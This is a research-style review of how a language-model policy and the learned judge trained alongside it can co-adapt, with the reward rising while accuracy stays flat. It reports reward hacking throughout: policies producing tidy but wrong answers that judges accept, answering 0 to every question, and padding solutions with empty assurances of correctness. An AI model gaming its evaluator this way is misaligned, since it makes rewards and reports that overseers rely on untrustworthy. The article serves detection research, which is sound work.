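# Detecting Co-adaptation Between a Policy and the Judge That Is Trained Alongside It

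## What does it mean for a policy and its judge to adapt to each other?

Reinforcement learning improves a language model, called the policy, by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts and shifting the model toward whatever scored well. Sometimes a short program can do the scoring, for instance by comparing a final number with an answer key. Many tasks can't be scored by such a program, so developers use a second learned model to score the first. Any learned scorer whose verdict serves as the reward is called a judge. It may be a reward model that outputs a number, a verifier that marks an answer right or wrong, or a general-purpose language model prompted for a grade. Some judges look only at the final answer, and others grade each step of the reasoning. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) applies this division to some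 forty verifier designs.

In many recent training runs, developers update the judge while the policy is still learning from its scores, and in some designs the same weights serve as both policy and judge. These runs can go wrong through co-adaptation, in which the policy and the judge change in response to each other so that they agree more and more often, while the answers become no more correct. The average reward still rises because it comes from the judge's scores.

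### One training step

For example, suppose a policy is asked how far a train goes in two hours if it covers 60 km in 45 minutes, and the correct answer is known to be 160 km. The policy samples four answers. The first reaches 160 km by sound working. The second and third give 120 km and 135 km, with obvious mistakes. The fourth gives 150 km, in tidy, confident steps with one mistake in the middle. The judge reads each answer and returns 1 to accept it or 0 to reject it. It accepts the first answer, and also the fourth because it misses the mistake.

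The update then compares each reward with the average of its group. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method of this kind, the push on an answer is its "advantage", which *RL Tango* (2025) computes for its own answer-writing model as

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training adjusts the policy's weights to make the first and fourth answers more likely and the other two less likely. A cap limits how far one step can move the policy, and a penalty usually discourages it from moving far from a reference model. The process then repeats with the next batch of questions.

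The training step reinforces the correct answer, 160, and the wrong answer, 150, equally because it uses only the judge's verdicts and has no access to the truth about the trains. Researchers say that a policy "exploits" its judge when training shifts it toward answers that the judge overrates, but the word doesn't imply intent. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the optimizer doesn't need to represent the judge's weakness, since retaining high-scoring outputs can be enough.

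The formula also implies that when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, an accept-or-reject judge that makes no errors gives them equal rewards, and the policy learns nothing from that group. Any update such a group does produce comes from the judge's mistakes. These groups can be common. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that 57% of the groups in its training had either eight right answers or eight wrong ones.

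### Why developers update the judge

The simplest arrangement is to train the judge once, freeze it, and then train the policy against it. But the judge learned to tell good answers from bad ones on an earlier model's outputs, and after enough training the policy may produce answers unlike anything in that data.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed aligning an agent (the policy, in their setting) by learning a reward model from a user's feedback. They argued for collecting this feedback online, while the agent trains. They observed that agents learn to exploit frozen reward models, and that once the feedback stops, nobody can correct the loopholes the agent finds. If the user keeps giving feedback on the agent's current behaviour, the reward model can be updated for new situations the agent reaches, and the user can notice exploits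 and rate them poorly.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes agents that learned nine games without access to the score. An annotator compared pairs of clips less than two seconds long, a reward model learned from the comparisons, and both the agent and the reward model kept learning throughout the run. The experimenters then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than under online training in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the return predicted by the reward model rose while the real score fell sharply. Lasting reward hacking appeared only when the feedback had stopped. An ablation in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) had found a similar problem in Pong,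 where training with an offline reward model led to endless volleys.

In the Atari work, the fresh labels came from human contractors or, in most runs, from a program that read the true game score. On the full schedule, each run used 6,800 labels, 500 at the start and the rest spread over training. A label source that neither the policy nor the judge can influence is an anchor. The experiment is therefore evidence for updating a judge with an anchor, but not for updating one without. Even with the anchor, performance sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy.

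Developers also keep training the judge because a frozen one may limit how much the policy can improve. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that a frozen reward model cannot improve during training, so the quality of the original human data limits everything downstream. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) goes further, claiming that a sufficiently capable policy will eventually break any fixed verifier. That seems too strong as a description of actual runs. The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* was calibrated without seeing the policy's answers, and its average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy across the 25,600 answers in each run. Exploitation is evidently not automatic, although the policy was a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and a longer or harder run might have ended differently.

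### Loops in which the judge changes

The oldest design retrains a separate reward model on new policy outputs. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* ran three processes at the same time: the policy acted and learned to raise its predicted reward, a human compared clips of its recent behaviour, and the reward model was refitted to all the comparisons so far. Later pipelines for language models repeat the cycle in rounds, with new preference labels from people or another model.

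Self-rewarding models grade their own answers instead of relying on a separate judge. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading answers. For each new prompt, the model wrote four answers, graded each one three times from 0 to 5, and averaged each answer's grades. The researchers then trained the next version of the model on pairs of the best and worst answers, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. That version graded its own answers for the following round, and the process used no human labels beyond the initial fine-tuning data.

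Over three versions, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its average answer length also grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters or tokens (the unit is not stated), and the researchers noted that longer answers tend to have higher estimated quality. They left open whether reward hacking could occur in their framework. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) argued that earlier methods had trained the model's answers but neglected its judging, and added a step in which the model also grades its own judgments.

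The remaining family trains a generator (the policy) and a verifier (the judge) together. *RL Tango* trains two separate models in turn, each for some number of steps. The verifier writes out a check of each step and a final verdict, and it receives its own reward when that verdict matches the answer key. *V1* (2026) uses one model for both jobs and draws both kinds of training from the same sampled solutions, so the verifier always trains on the policy's current outputs. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) also uses one model for both. It trains the verifier on a mix of examples with known labels and recent policy outputs that have only pseudo-labels.

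The source of the judge's training labels is probably a better way to distinguish these loops than their architecture. *RL Tango* checks every verdict against an answer key. *Soft-SVeRL* has outside grounding for part of its data. The self-rewarding loop has none after its first round of fine-tuning, so a judge that has begun to err produces the training data for its own next update. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that a loop without outside grounding can collapse into shortcuts that the policy and judge share.

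Because the judge changes during training, "the judge" is ambiguous. The live judge is the version at the current training step, which supplies the reward. A frozen copy is an earlier checkpoint kept unchanged for comparison. A gold judge is a separate judge that developers treat as the standard and never use for training.

### Counting the judge's mistakes

Checking whether a judge is right about an answer requires a gold label, which is a verdict on correctness from outside the training loop. The label can come from a reference answer, a unit test for code, or a careful human. Suppose the policy produces 100 answers, and each has both a gold label and a verdict from the judge.

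| | Correct by gold label | Wrong by gold label | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| Judge rejects | 4 | 48 | 52 |
| All | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 36 of 40, or 90%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts, here 12 of 60, or 20%. The judge-truth gap is the share of all answers that the judge accepts minus the share that are correct, here 48% minus 40%, or 8 percentage points.

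Both rates are needed to describe a judge, because one that rejects everything has a perfect FPR of zero but is useless. This happened early in *RL Tango*'s training, when nearly all the generator's answers were wrong. The verifier quickly collapsed to rejecting every answer, until the experimenters gave more weight to the rare correct ones.

Judges vary widely in how often they accept wrong answers. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested several judges on 4,530 answers to questions about perovskite solar cells. When given a reference answer, Claude Opus accepted 0.1% of the wrong answers and the much smaller Qwen3-8B accepted 17%. Without a reference, as in a training loop that has no answer key, Qwen3-8B accepted 58%.

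Gold labels also have flaws. Wahi calls true reward an idealization. In practice, it means tests or expert reviews that can be wrong, and Wahi asks each study to state what its independent evaluation actually measures. For example, an exact-match check on the final number would pass an answer that reached 160 km through two errors that cancel out.

### Exploitation, drift and joint improvement

In the first case, training continues from the situation in the table with the judge fixed, and the policy exploits it. The judge would still give any particular answer the same verdict, so only the answers have changed. Perhaps the policy still gets 60 answers wrong, but they now resemble the tidy 150 km answer and the judge accepts 45 of them. Its FPR has risen from 20% to 75% even though its weights are the same, because an error rate depends on both the judge and the answers it grades. The Atari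 agents with frozen reward models are an example of this case.

In the second case, the policy and the judge both change, but the share of correct answers stays the same. The policy produces more convincing mistakes, and the judge, after its own updates, accepts mistakes it would once have rejected. If the judge now passes 39 of the 40 correct answers and 51 of the 60 wrong ones, the acceptance rate is 90% while accuracy is still 40%. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) trains one small set of added weights both to write programs and to compare them. It treats as a central risk that these shared weights can shift in a way that raises the training reward without improving results on unseen problems.

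Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured something very close to it. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered grade-school mathematics questions, judged its own answers and trained on the result. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy against a hidden answer key stayed near 20%. Zhou had suppressed the model's written reasoning to keep accuracy low, so the size of the effect is not typical. The first two cases are also hard to separate in real runs. When Zhou applied a frozen copy of the starting judge to the later wrong answers, its FPR had risen too, so much of the damage came from changes in the answers that would have fooled even a judge that never changed.

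The third case is the one developers hope for. Accuracy rises to 70%, and the judge accepts 67 of the 70 correct answers and 3 of the 30 wrong ones. Reward rises from 48% to 70%, and the increase reflects a real improvement in the policy's answers.

Papers use "co-adaptation" in different senses. Wang and colleagues use "evaluator–policy co-adaptation" for any repeated cycle in which developers repair the evaluator and the policy adapts to the repair. Wahi also defines co-adaptation by whether the scorer changes. *J-Zero* (2026) uses the word for a benefit, since its judge adapts to keep up with the latest policy. The narrower sense, in which agreement rises but correctness does not, is the useful one for detection.

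A policy and its judge do sometimes seem to improve together. *J-Zero*'s judge rose from 92.61% to 93.95% on RM-Bench, a standard test of reward models, and the self-rewarding model's agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports that a verifier that was not updated made more and more errors as its generator changed, while updating both together reduced the errors. But the first two results come from fixed test sets, and a judge can gain a point or two on those while getting worse at judging the answers that the current policy has learned to give.

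## How do a policy and its judge come to agree on wrong answers?

A policy can only find the weaknesses a frozen judge already has, but when the judge is also being trained, the policy's answers can help create new ones. This can happen because the two share weights, because the judge's training labels come from the policy's answers, or because the reward measures agreement instead of correctness. Some training setups have all three problems.

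### One set of weights for answering and judging

*Soft-SVeRL* trains a model to follow instructions with several parts, such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". Another model turns each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and the judge answers them one at a time. A response earns the full reward if it passes every item and part of the reward if it passes only some. A simple program can also check these instructions, so the experimenters could measure true accuracy separately.

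In the self-judging version, the same weights write the answers and grade them, which gives training two ways to raise the average reward. Take the earlier example, in which the policy got 40% of its answers right and the judge had a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20%:

average reward = 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.48

The average reward rises to 0.55 if the policy improves to 50% correct, or if the policy stays at 40% and the judge's FPR rises to about 32%. With a separate frozen judge, the policy could only raise its reward by changing its answers. With shared weights, one update can change both the answers and the grading, and you can't tell from the reward which of them changed. *Soft-SVeRL* calls this gradient coupling. Its end point is "always-yes collapse", in which the judge passes nearly every item of every answer and the policy has nothing left to learn from.

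This argument establishes that the objective does nothing to stop the judge from becoming lenient, but not that the judge will become lenient. GRPO treats each reward as a fixed number when it computes an update, so it doesn't directly optimize the judge's verdicts. The verdicts change because the judge and the policy share weights.

*Soft-SVeRL* reports training Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, on its own verdicts without any safeguards. The model's accuracy on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with checkable instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 steps. The paper describes the fall as "consistent with" always-yes collapse. That caution is right, because a falling test score doesn't by itself show that the judge grew lenient. Another run makes the explanation more plausible. When the judge was a fixed copy of the starting model, accuracy barely changed, going from 73.89% to 73.83%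 over 200 steps. The two runs had different lengths, so the comparison is only suggestive.

*Soft-SVeRL* gives a further reason to distrust a model that judges its own answers. When the same weights serve as policy and judge, the judge is likely to overrate the answers that the policy most readily generates.

The full method adds several safeguards. The judge votes more than once on each item, to reduce noise. Of its two kinds of training examples, those with known labels form the gold buffer, and the policy's recent answers form the replay buffer, with labels from the judge's own votes. With eight votes, an item with six or more yeses enters the buffer as satisfied, an item with three or fewer enters as failed, and the method discards the rest. Finally, a penalty lowers the judge's rate of yes votes on items that received at least one yes in an answer that did not pass as a whole. The shared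 weights then maximize

total = answer reward + λ<sub>v</sub> × judging accuracy − λ<sub>p</sub> × yes rate on failed answers

where the two λ values set the strength of the judge's training and of the penalty. The penalty skips answers that passed every item, since it would otherwise discourage deserved approvals. That leaves a gap. An answer that the judge wrongly passes on every item escapes the penalty, and only the gold buffer can counteract the mistake.

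With gold examples, three votes per item and a penalty weight of 0.5, accuracy reached 74.77% after 100 steps. Lowering the penalty weight to 0.1 gave 75.56%. There were further modest gains from adding the replay buffer, which raised accuracy to 76.27%, and from increasing the votes from three to eight, which raised it to 77.02%. With a separate frozen judge, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, the same policy reached 82.41% in 200 steps. The run without safeguards declined over 400 steps, so 100 steps is too short to establish how long the safeguards keep working.

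Sharing weights with a judge can hurt a policy even when the judge has no influence on the reward. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, unit tests scored every program, so a lenient judge could not inflate the reward. The experimenters trained only an adapter, a set of added weights that made up less than 1% of a coding model with 3 billion parameters. One run learned from the unit tests alone. A second run also taught the adapter to pick the better of two programs and to repair failing ones, using programs from that run's own training.

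By the fifth round, the run with the extra tasks had a KL divergence from the original model of 0.0822, about 34 times the 0.0024 of the run without them. KL divergence measures how much the probabilities that two models assign to the same text differ. The average length of the programs it trained on fell from 185 tokens to 95 by that round and 86 by the next, while the other run's average stayed near 180. Over six rounds, the run with the extra tasks raised its pass rate on the training problems from 59.3% to 69.6%, but its score on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems that it never trained on, fell from 79.9% to 77.4%.

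The proposed explanation is that choosing between two programs takes a single token, so training on this comparison pushes the adapter toward short outputs. The experiment is only partly evidence about judging, because repair had twenty times the weight of comparison, and marking a single program right or wrong had a weight of zero. The experimenters used one random seed, and the extra tasks added training steps, which could account for some of the drift. The drop on HumanEval is about four problems. The changes in KL divergence and length are much larger and steadier, so they are better evidence that something went wrong.

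### Training labels taken from the policy's own answers

The replay buffer in *Soft-SVeRL* shows how a judge's mistake can become its training data. Suppose seven of the judge's eight votes wrongly mark an item as satisfied. The filter stores the item as satisfied, and the judge then trains on its own error. Vote thresholds like this filter's remove verdicts on which the votes are split, but they can't remove a mistake the judge makes consistently.

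*Soft-SVeRL* mixes in gold labels, but other loops derive every label from the policy. In *CoVerRL* (2026), one model again plays both roles. It samples several solutions to a problem and takes the most common final answer as a provisional label, or pseudo-label. It then judges the candidate solutions and filters out problems where the reasoning looks flawed, because a policy can repeat one error so often that the wrong answer becomes the most common.

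*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* sorts problems by the size of the majority. When the majority is large, its answer is used to train the judge. When it is small, the judge checks each leading candidate several times, and its verdicts determine the label. Both designs use a judge to catch voting errors but train that judge on the results of votes. *TRUER* (2026) accepts that the interaction can improve the labels but objects that the judge's training targets still depend on consensus.

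If seven of eight answers to the train question are now 150 km, the judge is trained to accept the tidy solution with a mistake in the middle and to reject the sound one that reaches 160 km. Later, on a similar question where the vote is split, the judge may well choose the candidate that contains the same mistake. That would turn the policy's own error into a label and reward the policy for repeating it.

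How often this happens depends on how often majorities are wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions on which the most common answer was wrong rose sharply with difficulty. The labels are therefore least reliable on hard problems, where a policy probably has the most to learn.

### Agreement as the reward

Some methods have no separate judge and instead reward the policy when its answers agree with each other. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the policy answers the same question several times. Each answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. Related methods reward the policy for being confident in its own output. In both cases the reward is computed from the policy's current outputs, so the "judge" changes at every training step.

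A short calculation explains why such rewards favour whatever the policy already prefers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse a simplified reward equal to the chance that another sample agrees. If the policy gives answer *i* with probability p<sub>i</sub>, the advantage of that answer is

advantage of *i* = p<sub>i</sub> − (p<sub>1</sub>² + p<sub>2</sub>² + …)

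where the sum in brackets is the average reward. Suppose the policy answers 150 half the time, the correct 160 in 30% of cases and 120 in the remaining 20%. The average reward is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so the advantages are +0.12 for 150, −0.08 for 160 and −0.18 for 120. Training makes the correct answer rarer, and the lead of 150 grows from step to step. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* describes the same spiral under majority voting, in which a false majority wins more votes after every update and becomes harder for the model to correct.

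Hwang and Hwang also ran TTRL on a language model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They picked 128 competition problems so that the most common answer was wrong at the start on half of them. They counted a problem as collapsed when one answer made up at least 95% of the samples that contained an answer. After 200 steps, 66–79% of the eligible problems had collapsed, depending on the random seed. (Problems that the policy had nearly settled before training were not eligible.)

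Single-attempt accuracy rose from 35.4% to 48.1%, since a policy that concentrates on its majority answer does better wherever the majority is right. But given 32 attempts, the collapsed policy produced at least one correct answer on only 56.1% of the problems. When Hwang and Hwang added a reward bonus for rare answers, which prevented almost all of the collapse, that figure was 71.0%, although single-attempt accuracy was only 36.5%. Collapse also removed correct answers that an outside judge could have picked out. When an outside reward model chose the best of 32 answers, accuracy was 52.6% with the collapsed policy, 56.9% with the bonus and 60.3% with the model before any training.

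The bonus worked when it was added to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, but at the same strength it left 62–77% of the problems collapsed when it was added after the division. It also can't turn a wrong majority into a right one, because it treats all answers alike. The experiment covers one model family and problems chosen to be difficult, so the percentages don't carry over to ordinary training.

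A policy can settle on an answer that has nothing to do with the question. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models on two sets of mathematics problems with three kinds of self-generated reward: majority vote, self-certainty and low entropy (little uncertainty over the next word). Validation accuracy collapsed with all three rewards on both sets. The accuracy of the majority-vote labels rose briefly, then fell to nearly zero. Yet majority voting and low entropy reached the highest rewards of the methods compared.

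In one of their examples, the task is to find m + n, where m/n is the value of a nested fraction. The model trained on majority votes worked through every step correctly and reached 109 + 33 = 142, but gave 0 as its final answer. A policy that answers 0 to every question earns full reward because its answers always match the majority vote. The model trained for low entropy repeated itself until it reached the length limit, since repetitive text is easy to predict.

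Zhang and colleagues tried to make agreement a more reliable sign of correctness by rewording each question and using the vote on one version as the label for the other. Training stayed stable on a set of 7,500 problems but still collapsed on another set of about 14,000. Both votes came from the same policy, which can give the same wrong answer to both versions.

### Why many wrong votes do little harm

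Majority-vote training nevertheless often recovers most of the benefit of training on true labels, even though some of its labels are wrong. This is partly because of what *TRUER* calls the "lucky hit" effect, in which a wrong label still gives some answers the correct reward. Suppose the correct answer is 160, and of eight sampled answers, three are 150, two are 160, and the other three are different wrong numbers. The vote picks 150, but the three scattered answers still correctly earn 0. This protection disappears as the policy concentrates on one wrong answer. If seven answers are 150 and one is 160, all eight rewards are wrong.

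*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers a more general explanation. All prompts adjust the same weights, and at normal batch sizes less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a prompt comes from that prompt, with the rest coming from other prompts. Wrong labels therefore matter only to the extent that the errors on different prompts push the weights in a common direction. In the five models measured, the errors were as scattered as those of a random reward. The update from majority votes matched the update from gold labels as closely as two independent gold updates matched each other.

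This is a strong result about individual updates, but it doesn't guarantee the outcome of a long run, and training on gold labels still gave better final results. Errors also remained scattered at all the checkpoints studied, so the study can't be used to tell when they begin to converge.

The collapses above seem to involve errors that every prompt can share, such as a policy that answers 0 to everything and a judge that says yes to everything. Hwang and Hwang saw something similar when they had a model answer each of 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter and rewarded it for agreement. The model came to give the same letter for most of the questions, although the reward did not link them and only the model's weights were shared. If this reading is right, a judge with many unrelated errors may be safer to train against than one with fewer errors that all follow one pattern.

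### A late collapse, and the effect of a few true answers

Self-judgment can work well for some time before it fails. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. After each solution, they asked the model "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% and stayed close to that of a run rewarded using the true answers.

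Rentschler and Roberts then kept training long after accuracy had levelled off. Accuracy dropped sharply while the reward continued to rise. The solutions had become formulaic and detached from the problems. Some repeated the final answer over and over, and others contained empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Zhou's self-judging model did not go through a comparable period of improvement first.

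The judge in this long run was live, but updating it may not have caused the collapse. In a shorter comparison, the policy did about equally well with the live judge and with a frozen copy of the starting model. With two other frozen judges, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, accuracy peaked and then began to decline. Rentschler and Roberts attribute the empty phrases to acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with what one is told, which the starting model may already have had. The long run doesn't show whether the judge grew more lenient or the policy found an existing weakness. Averaging the live judge with three frozen models from other families didn't prevent the collapse.

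For a small fraction of the training prompts, the experimenters included the correct answer in the text that the judge read before giving its verdict. When they did this for 10% of prompts, accuracy remained stable throughout the extended run. At 1%, or about one prompt in each batch of 96, accuracy declined only slightly. The correct answers informed the judge's verdicts but were not used as labels to train it.

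Giving the judge the true answers to 1% of prompts nearly suffices, which is surprising because the other 99% still reward the trick. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's notion of correctness. The reward's logarithmic form may also matter. If empty assurances raise the judge's probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99%, the reward rises by only about 0.1. If the judge has the true answer and gives a wrong one a 0.1% probability of "Yes", the reward is about −6.9. One such rejection can offset dozens of small gains, and the policy can't avoid it by behaving differently on the anchored prompts, because only the judge is given the true answers. If this explanation is right, 1% might be too little for a judge that returns only 0 or 1. The experiment also used easy problems with whole-number answers, so a judge with the true answer had little room for error.

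### How quickly the judge changes

If a judge goes wrong by following the policy too closely, updating it less often might help. Sarr (2026) tested this in a toy model, described in the personal blog post *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*. The policy writes sequences of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, so only 4,096 outputs are possible. Each output has a fixed true quality that the judge can't see. The judge starts out partly right about quality and then trains on the policy's outputs. With so few possible outputs, Sarr could calculate the policy's average quality and the judge's accuracy exactly, without sampling.

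| How the judge changed | True quality of the policy's outputs | Judge's rank correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| After every policy update | 1.59 | 0.449 |
| Never | 1.61 | 0.718 |
| Once per 10 policy updates | 1.91 | 0.674 |
| Once per 10, plus correction from a small labelled sample | 1.98 | 0.715 |
| Continuous correction toward true quality | 2.21 | 0.993 |

When the judge changed after every policy update, quality improved once and then stayed almost flat, while the judge's average score for the policy kept climbing. By the third round the policy was producing nearly the same output every time, so the judge was learning from increasingly similar examples. Slower updates kept the policy's outputs varied for longer and kept the judge more accurate.

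The frozen judge correlated better with true quality than the judge that changed once every ten updates, yet the policy it trained was hardly better than the one from the fastest loop. Accuracy over all possible outputs evidently isn't enough, and a judge may need some updating to remain useful on the outputs the policy reaches. These results are averages over five runs, and one bad run lowered the fastest loop's mean. Sarr also tried several update intervals and reported the best, so the advantage of slow updates is probably somewhat overstated. The model involves no language, and Sarr does not claim that the numbers would hold for larger systems.

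Some evidence from real language models points the same way. In another version of their method, Zhang and colleagues took the majority-vote labels from a "teacher", a slowly changing copy of the policy. At each step, the teacher's weights become a weighted average of its old weights and the policy's current ones, with the policy's share starting at about 1% and shrinking during training. The teacher's labels became steadily more accurate, whereas those of a fixed teacher hardly improved. Qwen3-8B-Base reached 94.0% on GSM8K with the slow teacher, against 88.4% with the fixed one, and training with the slow teacher stayed stable on both problem sets. The slow teacher's labels still come from votes, though, so a wrong answer that keeps winning the vote would eventually become the teacher's label too.

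## Why can the reward curve look healthy while accuracy does not improve?

Developers usually follow a training run by plotting the average reward at each step. When the judge returns only 1 or 0, that average is the share of answers it accepts. This share depends on how many answers are correct, how often the judge accepts wrong answers, and how often it rejects correct ones, so a change in any of the three can raise the curve.

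### What the average reward contains

Let *a* be the policy's accuracy. The judge accepts a fraction TPR of the correct answers and a fraction FPR of the wrong ones, so

acceptance rate = *a* × TPR + (1 − *a*) × FPR

Subtracting *a* from both sides gives the judge-truth gap:

gap = (1 − *a*) × FPR − *a* × (1 − TPR)

The first term is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are correct but rejected. If a judge wrongly accepts 10 answers in 100 and wrongly rejects 10 others, the two terms cancel and its acceptance rate equals the policy's accuracy, even though a fifth of its verdicts are wrong.

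The gap is largest, at 1 − *a*, when the judge accepts every answer. A judge can't accept more than 100% of answers, so no experiment could falsify this upper bound, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. An experiment can only test whether training pushes the gap close to the bound and whether accuracy stays the same. The second test matters because Zhou usually computes the bound from the policy's accuracy before training.

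At the start of Zhou's main experiment, accuracy was 0.209, the TPR was 0.964 and the FPR was 0.651:

0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716

So the judge accepted about 72% of the answers before any training, and roughly 72% of those accepted answers were wrong.

With these error rates, the identity implies that one more percentage point of accuracy raises the acceptance rate by only 0.31 points, which is the difference between the TPR and the FPR. One more point of FPR raises it by 0.79. A policy that starts with low accuracy and a lenient judge can therefore gain more reward by getting more of its wrong answers accepted than by raising its accuracy by the same number of percentage points. The identity doesn't show which of the two is easier to learn.

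### The self-play experiment in full

In each round, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions. It then judged each answer using the question, the working and the final answer, but no reference answer, and accepted those it scored at least 0.5 out of 1. DPO then trained the model to prefer an accepted answer over a rejected answer to the same question. To measure true accuracy, Zhou compared the model's final answers with the dataset's solutions on 1,319 separate test questions. Neither the policy nor the judge had access to this check.

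Averaged over three random seeds, acceptance rose from 0.716 to 0.938 while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. A developer who saw only the acceptance rate and assumed that the judge's error rates were constant would have calculated from the identity that accuracy had risen to about 92%.

In the one seed for which Zhou gives the full error rates, the TPR barely moved while the FPR rose from 0.651 to 0.906. The judge was then accepting correct answers only 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones. If the policy's accuracy had doubled at that stage, from 20% to 40%, the acceptance rate would have risen by only about one point. An inflated reward can hide later gains in accuracy as well as a lack of improvement.

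The final gap was 0.735, but a gap of 0.507 already existed before training, so self-play added about 0.23. Wahi recommends reporting this change from the starting policy because it separates a judge that was badly calibrated all along from one that training has made worse.

Zhou also ran a control in which the exact-match check replaced the judge as the reward, with the same algorithm and data. The gap moved by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by 0.03. Under the judge's reward, acceptance rose by 0.14 and accuracy stayed flat. This is good evidence that training on the judge's verdicts caused the inflation, not DPO alone. But accuracy rose by only 0.03 even with the exact-match reward, so the short training recipe probably explains much of the flat accuracy. Accuracy can also stay flat for reasons unrelated to the judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a policy with 0.5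 billion parameters made no detectable gain even on gold labels, although one with 1.5 billion did.

The effect doesn't appear in every run. Zhou repeated the loop with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, using five seeds and 256 test questions for each.

| Seed | Acceptance before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.652 → 0.813 | 0.242 → 0.234 |
| 1 | 0.656 → 0.863 | 0.242 → 0.234 |
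| 2 | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.242 → 0.230 |
| 3 | 0.652 → 0.816 | 0.242 → 0.254 |
| 4 | 0.652 → 0.641 | 0.242 → 0.242 |

Three seeds inflated and two did not, and only chance separated them. In the inflated runs, the FPR rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82, and the share of answers cut off at the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. With the Qwen model, the wrong answers the judge accepted instead became shorter on average, with tidy structure and bad arithmetic, so a developer watching only for growing length would have missed them.

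Zhou's main setting was also unusually prone to a gap between acceptance and accuracy, because the policy's reasoning was suppressed and it failed questions it could otherwise mostly solve. The core runs lasted two iterations, but a five-iteration version, checked on 128 questions, also ended with acceptance near 0.9 and no clear change in accuracy. When the models could reason before answering, their starting accuracy was 76–88% and the gap after training was only 0.09 to 0.13. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, starting accuracy was 89% and the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were correct.

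A small gap at high accuracy is weak evidence that the judge is sound, because the bound leaves little room for a large one. In one of the runs with reasoning, the gap was only 0.086, yet the judge accepted 54% of wrong answers. A policy that starts well can also still develop a large gap. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a policy that had to cite the features behind a decision. The policy started with a true reward of 0.731. After 150 steps against a weakened verifier, the verifier's reward was 0.940 and the true reward had fallen to 0.667. The policy had learned to cite far too many features, for instance eight where three were enough, which made it trivial for the cited set to be sufficient. With the exact verifier as the reward, the same policy reached 0.871, so it could have improved, but training on the weakened verifier's reward made it worse.

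### Did the judge change in this experiment?

Zhou's title and set-up suggest co-adaptation, since the same model answers and judges. Whether the result is an example of it depends on which version of the model gave the verdicts. Zhou never states this for the headline figures, but the numbers suggest it was the starting model.

When Zhou applied the frozen starting judge to the later wrong answers, its FPR rose from 0.44 to 0.93 for the 8-billion-parameter policy and from 0.65 to 0.89 for the 4-billion-parameter one. The main results list the same FPR, 0.930, for the larger policy after self-play. For the smaller policy, the paper repeats 0.65 and 0.89 when it describes what happened to the judge that supplied the reward. Because an updated judge would be unlikely to produce such exact matches, the main results probably used the frozen judge too.

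The timing supports the same conclusion. The main comparison is between iteration 0 and iteration 1. In the Gemma runs, which followed the same protocol, accuracy at iteration 0 was 0.242 for every seed, even in parallel runs that used a different reward, so the iteration 0 measurement must come before any training. The iteration 1 measurement then follows a single update, which used preference pairs chosen by the starting model. On this reading, an updated judge had not yet supplied any of the reward.

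The headline result is therefore better evidence that the policy exploited a fixed judge than that the two co-adapted. Consistent with this, the later wrong answers also fooled models from other families, whose weights had not changed. The five-iteration run may include some co-adaptation, because the updated model could have judged its own answers in the later rounds. The judge-truth gap can't distinguish exploitation from co-adaptation, since it rises whether the answers become more convincing or the judge becomes more lenient.

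### Why more logging doesn't help

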